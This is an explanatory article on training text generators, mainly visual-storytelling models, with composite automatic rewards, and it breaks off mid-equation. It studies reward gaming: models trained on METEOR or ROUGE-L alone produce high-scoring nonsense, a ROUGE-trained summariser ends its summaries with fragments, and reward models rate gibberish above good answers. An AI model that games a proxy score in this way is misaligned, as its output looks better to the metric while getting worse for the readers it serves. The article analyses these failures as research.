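# Composite Rewards for Text Generation and Where They Part from Human Judgement

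## Training a text generator on automatic scores

A composite reward combines two or more automatic scores of a text into one number, and a text generator is then trained to produce text that scores higher. The practice grew out of machine translation and image captioning, where researchers already had formulas for comparing a system's output with a human-written text. By 2026 the scores also included those from a second language model that marks the text against a list of criteria. Designers combine scores because no single one captures what readers mean by good writing. Even so, training may raise the combined score while people judge the text no better, or worse.

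### Visual storytelling and the VIST dataset

Visual storytelling, the task of writing a story for a sequence of photos, shows the difficulty. Huang, Ferraro and colleagues (2016) introduced the task in *Visual Storytelling*, together with a dataset now known as VIST. A story differs from a set of captions. Modi and Parde (2019) print both for the same five VIST photos of a museum visit in *The Steep Road to Happily Ever After*. The first caption reads "A woman looking at a collection of tribal masks on the wall". The story begins "I went to the natural history museum today" and ends with the narrator's favourite exhibit, an old covered wagon. The writer supplied the details that the visit happened today and that the narrator had a favourite, which no photo shows.

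VIST contains 10,117 albums from the photo site Flickr, with 210,819 photos. Huang and colleagues searched for events that people describe as belonging to someone, such as "John's birthday party", and kept albums of 10 to 50 photos taken within 48 hours. For each album, two crowd workers each picked at least five photos and wrote a sentence or phrase for every photo they picked. Three more workers each chose one of those two photo sequences and wrote a new story for it. Every album has five human-written stories, which serve as references for judging a generated story. The references for one album can describe two different selections of photos. In *No Metrics Are Perfect*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) removed broken images, which left 40,098 five-photo stories for training, 4,988 for validation and 5,050 for testing. VIST is still in use, and *MMCOMET* (2026) reports its storytelling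 results on it.

Many different stories can suit the same photos. Wang and colleagues give the example of a boy and a girl sitting on a porch with backpacks. In one story, a brother and sister look forward to their first day of school and to making new friends. In the other, a brother does not want to talk to his sister, the two make up, and their parents arrive. The two stories share few content words beyond "brother", "sister" and "happy", so any method that scores a story by its closeness to a reference will give one of them a low score when the other is the reference.

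### Maximum-likelihood training

The text generator in training is the policy: a probability distribution over texts given an input, which here is the photo sequence. It produces a text one word at a time. Training usually starts with maximum likelihood, which takes a human-written text and raises the probability that the policy assigns to each of its words, given the words before it. For a text of T words, w1 to wT, the procedure minimises

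L = −[log p(w1) + log p(w2 | w1) + … + log p(wT | w1, …, wT−1)],

where every probability also depends on the photos.

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, identified two faults in this procedure. The first is exposure bias. The model always continues a human's words during training but continues its own in use, so an early mistake leads to contexts that were absent from its training, and errors accumulate. The second is that the loss works word by word and never measures the text as a whole. L depends only on the probabilities of the reference's own words, so a model that spreads the rest of its probability over good alternative stories has the same loss as one that spreads it over nonsense.

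Huang and colleagues had a third problem, dull output. Their first storytelling model wrote sentences such as "This is a picture of a dog", which they blamed on maximum-likelihood training. The search method was also partly responsible. The model had looked for high-probability stories by keeping ten candidates open at each step. When the team had the same model take the most probable word each time instead, its score on METEOR, one of the metrics described next, rose from 23.1 to 27.8.

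### What the overlap metrics count

Four metrics from neighbouring fields became the usual ways to evaluate generated stories. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) gives the formulas for all four. Three of them use n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) or something closely related.

- **BLEU**, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, designed for machine translation, measures what share of the generated text's n-grams also occur in a reference, for runs of one to four words. It caps the credit for repeating an n-gram and lowers the score of texts that are too short. BLEU-4 takes a geometric mean of the four shares, so a text without one matching four-word run scores zero unless the software smooths the counts.
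- **METEOR** pairs up words in the generated text and the reference, and accepts shared stems, synonyms and paraphrases as well as exact matches. It combines the matched share of each text, then lowers the score if the matches lie scattered in many short pieces.
- **ROUGE-L** finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score combines the length of that series as a share of each text, and usually favours coverage of the reference.
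- **CIDEr** compares n-grams too, but gives more weight to those that are rare across the dataset, on the reasoning in *CIDEr* (2014) that phrases common to all images carry little information. It averages the similarity over all the references. A variant, CIDEr-D, adds a cap on repetition and a penalty for differences in length.

All four scores compare a story's wording with the references. None of them uses the photos, so a story that fits the photos but is worded differently from the references gets a low score.

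Even human writing scores low on this kind of test. Chen and colleagues collected one extra human caption per image and scored it as if a machine had written it. With five references per image, these captions averaged 0.217 on BLEU-4 and 0.252 on METEOR, where 1 is a perfect match. With forty references per image, on a random set of 5,000 images, the averages were 0.471 and 0.335. The captions were the same sort of text in both cases, so much of the shortfall came from having too few references to cover the acceptable wordings. Writers have far more freedom in stories than in captions. Modi and Parde examined machine-generated stories that had scored zero on CIDEr or BLEU-4 and found many of them sensible.

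Huang and colleagues compared automatic scores with human judgement on 3,000 VIST stories. Five judges rated each story on whether, if the photos were their own, they would like to use such a story to share the experience with friends. These ratings correlated at 0.22 with METEOR and 0.08 with BLEU. All the stories were human-written, which probably narrowed the range of quality and lowered the correlations. Still, 0.22 corresponds to only about 5 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

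### Policy-gradient training

Such a metric can't replace the loss in maximum-likelihood training directly. That training follows the slope of the loss, which changes slightly when the parameters change slightly. A metric computed on finished words has no slope to follow, because the score jumps when a word changes and otherwise stays the same. Ranzato and colleagues avoided this problem by using REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm from 1992, with BLEU and ROUGE-2 (a relative of ROUGE-L that counts matching two-word sequences) as rewards. The procedure has four steps.

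1. Sample one or more texts from the current policy.
2. Score each finished text. The score is its reward, r.
3. Subtract a baseline b, an estimate of what the policy typically scores on this input. The difference r − b is the advantage.
4. Adjust the parameters to make each sampled text more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

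A sampled text y contributes the step (r(y) − b) · ∇ log p(y), where ∇ log p(y) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make y more probable. Maximum likelihood takes the same kind of step on human-written text. Here the policy generates the text, and the advantage, r(y) − b, sets the sign and scales the size of the step.

Take a photo of children on a beach, and a toy policy that can produce only three sentences, each with probability one third. It samples each once, and a metric gives them these invented scores, with their average, 0.3, as the baseline:

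| Sampled sentence | Score | Advantage | Probability after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kids ran into the water. | 0.5 | +0.2 | 40% |
| They were happy to arrive at last. | 0.3 | 0 | 33% |
| This is a picture of a beach. | 0.1 | −0.2 | 27% |

Each probability in the last column is the old probability times e raised to the advantage (a step size of 1), rescaled so that the three sum to one.

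Subtracting a baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing the average direction of training. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) give a short proof in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. Because probabilities always sum to one, a constant added to every score cancels out in expectation, provided that it does not depend on the sampled text. Suppose the policy had drawn only the third sentence. Its raw score of 0.1 is positive, so without a baseline the update would make the worst of the three sentences more probable. With a baseline of 0.3, known from earlier samples, the update makes it less probable straight away.

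Systems differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Ranzato and colleagues trained a small regression model to predict it. Rennie and colleagues used the score of the text the policy produces when it takes the most probable word at every step, so that only samples better than this normal output gain probability. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes A Good Story?*, averaged the rewards of several sentences sampled for the same photo, as in the table. That average includes the sentence being scored, which makes the expected step a little smaller without changing its direction. GRPO, a more recent algorithm for language models, also compares each text with a group of samples for the same input, and normalises the rewards within the group (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning*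 (2025) applied GRPO to captioning.

The procedure needs a decent starting point. With a vocabulary of about 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, a random initial policy almost never samples anything worth reinforcing, and Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time. They started instead from a model trained by maximum likelihood, and most later systems have done the same. With such a start, the method clearly raises scores. Rennie and colleagues trained on CIDEr and raised the best CIDEr result on the public COCO captioning test from 104.9 to 114.7 (papers often multiply these scores by 100 or so). Because they trained on the same metric used in the test, the gain is good evidence that the optimisation works but weak evidence that readers would prefer the captions.

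### The KL penalty

The four steps keep a text readable only if the score depends on readability. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) includes samples from a language model trained on an artificial sentiment score with no other constraint. The samples contain strings such as "easily easily easily!", and adding a bonus for varied output did not help.

The usual remedy is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It charges the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of the starting model, which stays frozen. Instead of the plain reward, training maximises the average of

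r(y) − β · log[ p(y) / p_start(y) ],

where p_start is the starting model's probability for the text and β sets the size of the charge. If a text has become ten times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the text loses 0.23 from its reward. In practice, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations often compute the charge word by word along the text, while the reward itself arrives only at the end.

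Under the best policy for this objective, each text's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e raised to r/β, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues state in their survey. In the beach example, β = 1 gives 40, 33 and 27 per cent, the same figures as after the single update above, so training would stop there. With β = 0.1 the first sentence ends at about 87 per cent, and without any penalty it would go to 100. The penalty keeps out the gibberish because a text with a starting probability near zero needs an enormous reward to become common. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a statistical reason for the penalty when the reward comes from a trained model, which is that it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which that reward model was trained.

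The restraint holds back good departures from the starting model as well as bad ones. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between stability and optimality. It proposes a constraint that tightens only when outputs degrade, and reports substantially higher rewards in dialogue and code generation. Hu and colleagues instead anchored their storytelling model by keeping the maximum-likelihood loss alongside the reward in every update.

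### Proxies and composite rewards

A proxy is a measurable score used in place of the quality that people would judge. BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L and CIDEr are all proxies, and a policy trained on any one of them can learn to game it. One response is to train on several scores at once. In its simplest form a composite reward is a weighted sum,

r = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + … + wn·rn,

in which each component r1 to rn is a score of the same text and each weight w1 to wn is a number that the designer chooses. The four training steps stay as they were, with this r as the reward.

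How much a summed reward improves on a single metric depends on whether its components measure different things. Rennie and colleagues trained on several overlap metrics together but could not beat the overall performance of the model they had trained on CIDEr alone. This is unsurprising, since every component compared wording with the same references. Hu and colleagues combined three components meant to capture separate qualities of a story.

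In the beach example, a second component can change which sentence training favours most, depending on its weight. Suppose the previous sentence of the story was "The family drove all morning", and a second score measures how well each candidate follows it: 0.4 for the kids running into the water, 0.9 for the happy arrival and 0.2 for the picture of a beach. With both weights at 1, the totals are 0.9, 1.2 and 0.3, with an average of 0.8. The happy arrival, which had an advantage of zero, now has the largest, at +0.4. If the second weight is 0.2 instead, the totals are 0.58, 0.48 and 0.14, and the kids running into the water have the largest advantage again.

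## What happens when a single metric is the reward

Overlap metrics agree only weakly with readers' judgements of stories. In 2018, Wang and colleagues tested whether training on one of these metrics also does harm. They trained a storytelling model on BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L and CIDEr, one at a time, and compared the results on VIST. Training on METEOR or ROUGE-L produced nonsense that scored very high on the chosen metric. Training on BLEU or CIDEr hardly changed any score, and people found the stories easier to tell from human ones after CIDEr training.

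### One storytelling model, four rewards

The model turns each of the five photos into numerical features with a pretrained image network, writes one sentence per photo and joins the five into a story. The baseline version was trained by maximum likelihood with scheduled sampling, which reduces exposure bias by sometimes letting the model continue from its own previous word instead of the human writer's. The other versions were trained with policy gradients. These are their average test scores, with the score used as the reward in bold. The last row is AREL, a version with a learned reward.

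| Reward | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (maximum likelihood) | 62.3 | 13.7 | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 |
| BLEU | **62.1** | **13.9** | 34.6 | 29.0 | 8.9 |
| METEOR | 68.1 | 6.8 | **40.2** | 30.0 | 1.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 58.1 | 0 | 27.0 | **33.8** | 0 |
| CIDEr | 61.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 | 29.7 | **8.1** |
| Learned (AREL) | 63.8 | 14.1 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 9.4 |

Training on METEOR raised the METEOR score from 34.8 to 40.2, but BLEU-4 halved and CIDEr fell from 8.7 to 1.2. One of the resulting stories begins "We had a great time to have a lot of the" and continues with strings such as "They were to be in the". These words and short phrases appear in almost any English story, so they match a reference whatever the photos show. CIDEr fell because it gives most weight to rare phrases, and this text has none. BLEU-1, which counts matching single words, rose, and ROUGE-L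 rose slightly, so an evaluation that used only METEOR, BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L would have shown an improvement on all three.

The ROUGE-L run scored 33.8 on ROUGE-L but zero on both BLEU-4 and CIDEr, and its sample story is "we the was a . and to the ." repeated four times. An invented example shows how such nonsense can score higher on ROUGE-L than a sensible sentence. Take the reference "We drove to the beach and the water was a little cold", which has twelve words. The string "we the was a and to the" shares four words with it in the same order (we, the, was, a), which is 33 per cent of the reference and 57 per cent of the string. The sentence "The kids ran into the water" shares only three (the, the, water), which is 25 per cent of the reference and 50 per cent of the sentence.

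Huang and colleagues recommended METEOR for this task because, of the three measures they tried, it correlated best with human ratings. But the rated stories were all written by humans, so the correlation did not show how METEOR ranks strings like "to be in the".

Human stories don't score well on these metrics. *Visual Storytelling via Predicting Anchor Word Embeddings in the Stories* (Zhang, Hu and Sha, 2020) scored one human story per VIST album against the album's other four, and scored machine stories against four references too. The human stories averaged 28.4 on METEOR and 11.7 on BLEU-3. A reimplementation of the maximum-likelihood baseline from the 2018 experiment averaged 34.0 and 20.0, and it beat the human stories on every other metric as well. The number of references matters little here, since going from five to four lowered that model's METEOR score by only about one point.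 On METEOR, then, human stories score about 28, ordinary machine stories about 34 and METEOR-trained nonsense about 40. Human stories probably score lower because people write about particulars that other people's stories about the same photos do not mention. When a policy already scores above human stories, rewarding it for a higher score does not push it towards human writing.

### Sensible stories with a score of zero

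BLEU and CIDEr failed in the opposite way. When Wang and colleagues plotted BLEU-3 and CIDEr scores across the test set, a large number of stories scored near zero on both, and many of those stories made sense. One begins "I had a great time at the restaurant today. The food was delicious." It then repeats itself, but it is coherent and suits the photos. The reference story begins "The table of food was a pleasure to see!" and goes on to praise the chicken, the greens and the fruit. The two texts share the word pairs "of food" and "food was" but no three-word sequence.

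BLEU-3 is BLEU-4 without the four-word runs. It gives a story zero if no three-word run matches, no matter how many single words and word pairs do. The restaurant story has no matching three-word run, so it gets the same reward as a random string of words.

A reward like this gives policy-gradient training very little signal. Suppose the policy samples five stories for an album and all five score zero. The baseline is also zero, so every advantage is zero and the parameters do not change, even if one story is far better than the rest. If one story shares the phrase "had a great" with a reference, only that story gets a positive advantage, and the update makes the whole story more probable, including any flaws.

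CIDEr has a related problem. It compares a text with all the references for an image, and works well when those references agree. Captions of one image largely agree, and Rennie and colleagues succeeded in raising CIDEr by training a captioning model on it. Stories about one photo sequence differ from one another, so no story scores high, and the VIST averages stay below 10. *BERT-hLSTMs* (Su, Dai and colleagues, 2020) attributes both the sparse rewards and the gamed ones to the wide variety of good stories that could be written for the same photos.

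### CIDEr training and the human test

With so little to learn from, the BLEU and CIDEr runs ended with automatic scores close to where they had started. In the CIDEr run, CIDEr itself fell from 8.7 to 8.1, and the other scores moved by half a point or less.

Human judges disagreed with the automatic scores. Wang and colleagues showed crowd workers a human story and a machine story for the same photos and asked which one a human had written. They used 150 machine stories from each version, with five workers per story. Workers picked the baseline's story as the human one 22.4 per cent of the time, the BLEU-trained version's 23.4 per cent and the CIDEr-trained version's only 13.8 per cent. With 750 judgements for each version, the 8.6-point gap between the baseline and the CIDEr-trained version is unlikely to be due to chance. The problems with METEOR or ROUGE-L training would have shown up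 in the other metrics' scores, but the problem with CIDEr training did not show up in any automatic score.

A second test in the same paper makes the harm less certain. Workers compared stories from each version with AREL's stories for the same photos and chose the better one on three qualities. On expressiveness, which covered coherence, grammar, lack of repetition and style, the CIDEr-trained version got 26.6 per cent of the votes against AREL, while the baseline got 18.8 per cent. The CIDEr-trained version also lost to AREL by less than the baseline did on the other two qualities. CIDEr training may have made the stories easier to recognise as machine-written without making them worse on these three qualities. Wang and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. Both tests found sizeable differences between the two versions, even though their metric scores were practically equal.

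Other researchers have also found that metrics such as BLEU and METEOR correlate poorly with human judgement, and *Plot and Rework* (2021) lists eight visual storytelling papers that report this.

### Learning the reward from human stories

Wang and colleagues replaced the formula with a learned reward. In their method, AREL (Adversarial REward Learning), a second network called the reward model takes one sentence and its photo. It detects patterns of two, three and four words, combines them with the image features and outputs a number between fixed limits. Training became unstable without these limits. Unlike the four metrics, this reward depends on the photos.

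The method treats a reward as a description of which stories people write. Any reward R gives every possible story W a probability, in what physicists call a Boltzmann distribution:

p(W) = exp(R(W)) / Z.

A story whose reward is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. Dividing by Z, the sum of exp(R) over all possible stories, makes the probabilities add up to one. With the ideal reward, p matches the distribution of human stories.

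Nobody can compute Z, because there are far too many possible stories. AREL gets round this by training on a difference between two KL divergences. The first measures how far the human stories are from p, and the second how far the policy's stories are from p. The reward model's task is to make the first small and the second large. Each divergence contains log Z once, so it cancels in the subtraction. The only part left that depends on the reward model is

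(average R over generated stories) − (average R over human stories),

which the reward model minimises. Training starts from the maximum-likelihood model and alternates between two updates.

1. **Reward update.** With the policy fixed, sample stories from it and draw human stories from the training data. Adjust the reward model so that the human stories score higher and the generated ones lower.
2. **Policy update.** With the reward model fixed, take a policy-gradient step in which R(W) − log π(W) − b takes the place of the advantage. Here π(W) is the policy's own probability for the story and b is the baseline.

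The term −log π(W) is larger for stories that the policy rarely produces, which discourages the policy from settling on a few safe sentences. Unlike the KL penalty, it does not involve the starting model.

The alternation prevents the kind of exploit that ruined the METEOR run. METEOR gives "to be in the" the same credit throughout training. In AREL, once the policy begins to write such strings, the next reward update uses them as examples of generated text and lowers their reward.

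AREL barely improved on the baseline in the automatic metrics. It gained 0.2 on METEOR, 0.4 on BLEU-4 and 0.7 on CIDEr, and lost 0.2 on ROUGE-L. But it won the human comparisons by more than two to one.

| Quality | AREL better | Baseline better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the photos | 61.7% | 25.1% | 13.2% |
| Expressiveness | 66.1% | 18.8% | 15.1% |
| Concreteness | 63.9% | 20.3% | 15.8% |

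In a test that asked workers which story was written by a human, they picked AREL's 38.4 per cent of the time and the baseline's 22.4 per cent. The paper's text gives 45.8 per cent for AREL, which includes workers who were unsure.

Most of this improvement seems to come from learning a reward at all rather than from the Boltzmann form. Wang and colleagues also trained a standard generative adversarial network, or GAN. Like AREL, it has a second network that learns to tell human from generated stories, but its policy trains on a logarithm of that network's output rather than on the output itself. Workers took the GAN's stories for human ones 34.3 per cent of the time, about three quarters of the way from the baseline to AREL.

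### What the learned reward left uncured

Even so, workers correctly identified the human story 54.2 per cent of the time when the other story was AREL's. In one failed example, the human writer nicknamed a band "very loud band", while AREL's story had nothing similar. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of emotion and imagination.

A simpler method also soon matched AREL. Zhang and colleagues trained a model, without reinforcement learning, to predict one likely noun for each photo and gave the prediction to the story generator as an extra input. Workers preferred the resulting stories to AREL's on relevance (53.2 to 40.4 per cent), concreteness (45.1 to 38.1) and coherence (48.9 to 42.3). When readers chose among three stories for the same photos, 57.8 per cent preferred the human story, 19.9 per cent the noun-based model's and 18.0 per cent AREL's.

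The AREL reward model scores each sentence separately with its photo, so it does not measure how the sentences fit together. If the second sentence says that everyone went home and the fourth has them arriving, both can still score well. The three-part reward of Hu and colleagues later addressed this gap.

Models that learn from human stories also learn the imbalances in them, and can exaggerate them. Mentions of males outnumbered mentions of females by 2.06 to 1 in the VIST training stories and by 3.44 to 1 in the generated ones. Parties appeared 6.5 times as often as graduations in the training stories and 10.7 times as often in the generated ones. Wang and colleagues report these figures for their models in general, so the learned reward may not be the cause, but it did not correct the imbalance.

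A broader worry is that a network trained to separate human from machine text will rely on superficial cues, such as length or favourite words, and that the policy will learn only to imitate those. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, revived AREL's basic idea with large language models and responded to this worry. In their method, a language-model judge estimates the probability that an answer comes from the reference set, and that probability is the policy's only reward if the answer is in the required format. They argue that once the policy matches the references in length and wording, those features no longer help the judge, which has to find deeper differences.

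Their results support this where the judge is strong enough. When the task was to write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, the generator with a 32-billion-parameter judge and 4,000 training steps surpassed versions trained with an exact checker. In another test, the generator wrote abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grant proposals from their titles, and scientists found its abstracts harder to distinguish from real ones than those of leading commercial models. The second result is weaker evidence of quality, because an abstract that passes for a real one may still propose poor research, whereas any expression that reaches the target is correct.

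### ROUGE as a reward for summaries

ROUGE was designed to evaluate summaries, which leave a writer less freedom than stories do, but training on it alone still went wrong. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model to summarise news articles in three ways: by maximum likelihood, with ROUGE-L as the only reward, and with both objectives together. For 100 test articles, five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 on readability and relevance.

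| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The ROUGE-only model had the best scores and by far the least readable summaries. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button opens with two good sentences and ends "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the other two models' summaries of the article scored 41.58 and 44.00. The most common fault was short, broken-off sentences near the end. Switching the reward to ROUGE-2 did not help, as summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

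The mixed objective adds the two losses:

L = γ · L_reward + (1 − γ) · L_likelihood, with γ = 0.9984.

The likelihood loss has a weight of only 0.0016, but γ is meant to compensate for the different sizes of the two losses, so the weight does not show how much each one influences training. The likelihood term was strong enough to restore readability. Paulus and colleagues reasoned that it works as a language model, and fragments such as "In." and "And." are improbable as summary text. The mixed model scored 1.3 points lower on ROUGE-1 than the ROUGE-only model. The paper's abstract obscures this trade-off by crediting a single model with both a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and summaries that people found better, although the score came from the ROUGE-only model and people preferred the mixed model's summaries.

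In 2020 researchers at OpenAI collected a large set of human comparisons between summaries and trained a reward model to predict which summary people would prefer. They used its output as the reward for a model that summarised Reddit posts. People judged the resulting summaries better than those produced by optimising ROUGE, and better than the human-written references. A reward based on overlap can't reflect an improvement on the reference, because a copy of the reference gets the highest possible score. The models also produced summaries of news articles that were nearly as good as the human ones, without any training on news.

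A reward model trained on preferences is still a proxy, and a policy can exploit it too. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), Zhang, Huo and colleagues found meaningless text that leading reward models score above good reference answers. Training reward models on adversarial text helps to some extent. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained with such reward models drifted less from their starting model than policies trained with ordinary ones, and a language-model judge preferred their answers.

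### When BLEU alone was enough

An overlap metric can sometimes work well as the only reward. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU alone to train pretrained language models to follow instructions, and BLEU nearly matched a learned reward model. They trained with GRPO on the 5,000 prompts, mostly related to writing, on which the starting model had the lowest BLEU. For a model of 7 billion parameters, the average over four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6. The same training with a preference-based reward model reached 45.9, and supervised training on the reference answers reached 40.0. A control run with random rewards reached only 35.3, so the gain came from BLEU. Human evaluators rated the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained systems about equally.

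The policy could already write fluently, whereas the VIST model in the storytelling experiment had learned its English from some 40,000 short stories. Chang and colleagues also smoothed BLEU to avoid zero scores, and they made only one pass through the 5,000 prompts, which left less time for exploits to develop. The type of text is probably the most important difference. Good bilingual answers to a question about the world's population in 2000 share the number and the headings, and both raise the BLEU score. Good stories about a day at the beach need not share anything so specific.

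How well BLEU matched human judgement also depended on the references. Chang and colleagues measured how often BLEU and a human user preferred the same one of two answers. With five references written by language models, BLEU agreed with people 74.2 per cent of the time, close to the 76.7 per cent of the reward model they used in training. With a single reference from a weak model, agreement fell to 60.9 per cent, which is worse than always choosing the longer answer (65.1 per cent). When they put BLEU and a reward model's scores on a common scale and averaged them, the combination agreed with people more often than either did alone, so the two scores seem to capture different things.

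## A three-part reward for visual storytelling

Hu and colleagues trained their visual storytelling system, ReCo-RL, with a reward that combines scores for three qualities they expected of a good story. Relevance means that the story names what the photos show, coherence means that each sentence connects with the one before, and expressiveness means that the wording is varied. Raters clearly preferred ReCo-RL's stories to those of a version trained on BLEU. The published results do not show which scores led to that preference, but the coherence score probably contributed little.

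Hu and colleagues wanted to make machine-written stories less vague and repetitive. Their BLEU-trained model kept writing "great time" about photos for which a human writer had mentioned "flower girls". Their conference poster includes a machine-written wedding story with the line "At the end of the boat, we went to the boat."

ReCo-RL writes one sentence per photo, using two recurrent networks, a manager and a worker. The manager takes in the current photo, an average of all five photos and the worker's final state from the previous sentence, and outputs a vector that guides the worker as it writes the next sentence word by word. For comparison, Hu and colleagues also trained the same networks by maximum likelihood alone and with sentence-level BLEU as the reward, so differences between the three versions come from the training.

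### Relevance

The relevance score is a modified BLEU that counts single words and word pairs. A part-of-speech tagger, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, first finds the entities in the reference sentences for a photo. Each entity o gets a share F(o), which is the number of times the references mention it divided by the number of times they mention any entity. Every n-gram g in the generated sentence then gets the weight

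W(g) = 1 + β · (sum of F(o) over the reference entities that g contains),

where β is a number that the designer chooses. The weighted precision for runs of n words is

Pn = Σ matched(g) · W(g) / Σ count(g) · W(g),

with both sums running over the n-grams of the generated sentence. Here count(g) is how often g occurs in that sentence. As in BLEU, matched(g) is the same count, capped at the highest number of times g occurs in any single reference. The relevance score combines the two precisions:

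R = BP · √(P1 · P2).

BP is BLEU's penalty for short texts. For a sentence of ℓ words and a reference of r words, it equals 1 if ℓ ≥ r and exp(1 − r/ℓ) otherwise.

Suppose a wedding photo has two references, "the bride holds flowers" and "the bride and the girls laugh", and the model writes "the bride smiled". The bride appears twice in the references, and the flowers and the girls appear once each, so their shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. With β = 1, the weights are as follows.

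| N-gram | Weight | In a reference? |
|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | yes |
| bride | 1.5 | yes |
| smiled | 1 | no |
| the bride | 1.5 | yes |
| bride smiled | 1.5 | no |

The weighted precision for single words is 2.5/3.5 = 0.71, against 2/3 = 0.67 without weights. The precision for word pairs is 0.5 with or without weights, because both pairs contain the bride. The sentence has three words and the nearer reference has four, so BP is exp(1 − 4/3) = 0.72. R is 0.43, compared with 0.41 without the weights.

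The weights separate sentences that score the same under ordinary BLEU. "The bride smiled" and "the girls smiled" both have an unweighted word precision of 0.67, but the weighted precision is 0.71 for the first and 0.69 for the second, because only one reference mentions the girls. The size of this effect depends on β, and Hu and colleagues don't give its value. With β = 10, the weighted word precision of "the bride smiled" would be 0.88.

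Other faults of BLEU remain. If the model writes "the happy bride smiled", no word pair matches a reference, and R falls from 0.43 to zero unless the software smooths the counts. The entity shares can also be calculated from very few sentences. *RoViST* (Wang, Han and Poon, 2022) reports that 82.5 per cent of VIST stories have three references or fewer.

Hu and colleagues describe the extra weight as a reward for naming objects in the image, but the formula takes its entities only from the references. If the photo shows a cake that no reference mentions, the word "cake" lowers the precision like any other unmatched word. The coherence and expressiveness scores do not use the photos either. In this respect, ReCo-RL's reward is worse than AREL's learned reward, which took the image features as input.

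### Coherence

The coherence score comes from BERT, a pretrained language model. BERT receives the previous sentence and the current one, and a small added layer turns its output into the probability that the second follows the first:

C(y_i) = p(y_i follows y_{i−1}).

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for this on VIST. They used consecutive sentences from one story as positive examples. For negative examples, they joined two sentences from different albums to make sure the topics differed.

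That choice of negative examples matters because a model can separate such pairs by topic alone. "The bride walked in" and "We caught four fish" belong to different days. "The last guests left at midnight" and "The guests arrived at eight" are on the same topic, so the predictor may well accept them in that order, although it is wrong. Hu and colleagues wanted the score to capture correct order as well as a shared topic.

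*ALBERT* (2019), which describes a smaller relative of BERT, suggests that training a model to tell consecutive passages from passages of different documents doesn't teach it to recognise their order. A model trained this way was 90.5 per cent accurate at that task, but only 52.0 per cent accurate, which is about chance, at telling consecutive passages from the same passages swapped. A model trained on swapped passages was 86.5 per cent accurate at recognising order and 78.9 per cent accurate at the original task. The passages came from books and Wikipedia and were usually longer than one sentence, so the exact figures need not hold for VIST, but the training task was of the same kind. Wang, Han and Poon later applied this lesson to their own coherence metric, training it on adjacent story sentences with swapped pairs as the negative examples.

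The score also compares only neighbouring sentences. Like AREL's reward, it can miss a contradiction such as people arriving after they have gone home, as long as the sentence in between fits with both. In *Not (yet) the whole story*, Surikuchi, Fernández and Pezzelle (2024) changed the RoViST metric to compare each sentence with all the sentences before it.

### Expressiveness

For expressiveness, Hu and colleagues turned BLEU round and used the story's own earlier sentences as the references:

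E(y_i) = 1 − BLEU(y_i; y_1, …, y_{i−1}).

This version of BLEU counts runs of two, three and four words. It leaves out single words because it is meant to penalise repeated phrases, and any two English sentences are likely to share words such as "the".

Suppose an earlier sentence was "we had a great day" and the model now writes "we had a great time". Three of the new sentence's four word pairs appear in the earlier one, as do two of its three three-word runs and one of its two four-word runs. The geometric mean of 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2 is 0.63, so E is 0.37. If the model writes "a great time was had by all" instead, only the pair "a great" recurs. Without smoothing, BLEU is then 0 and E is 1, although the sentence adds just as little to the story.

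The score measures repetition of phrases, which is a narrow part of what "expressive" usually means. A dull sentence gets full marks if its wording is new. The score also doesn't penalise repetition within a sentence, as Wang, Han and Poon point out. They give the example "we had a good time and had a great time!", and their own metric compares phrases within a sentence as well as between sentences.

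BLEU's length penalty can raise the expressiveness score of a sentence that copies only part of an earlier one. If the only earlier sentence has ten words and the model copies its first five, every run of words matches, but the penalty lowers BLEU to exp(1 − 10/5) = 0.37, so the copied half-sentence gets an expressiveness score of 0.63. The same penalty lowers the relevance score of short sentences, which somewhat discourages the policy from writing them.

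### The sum and the joint training

The reward for a sentence is a weighted sum,

r(y_i) = λR · R(y_i) + λC · C(y_i) + λE · E(y_i),

and Hu and colleagues set all three weights to 1. Equal weights need not give the components equal influence, since their scores vary over different ranges.

Training begins with maximum likelihood alone. It then continues with two losses together, which for one photo are

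L = −log p(y*) + (b − r(y)) · log p(y),

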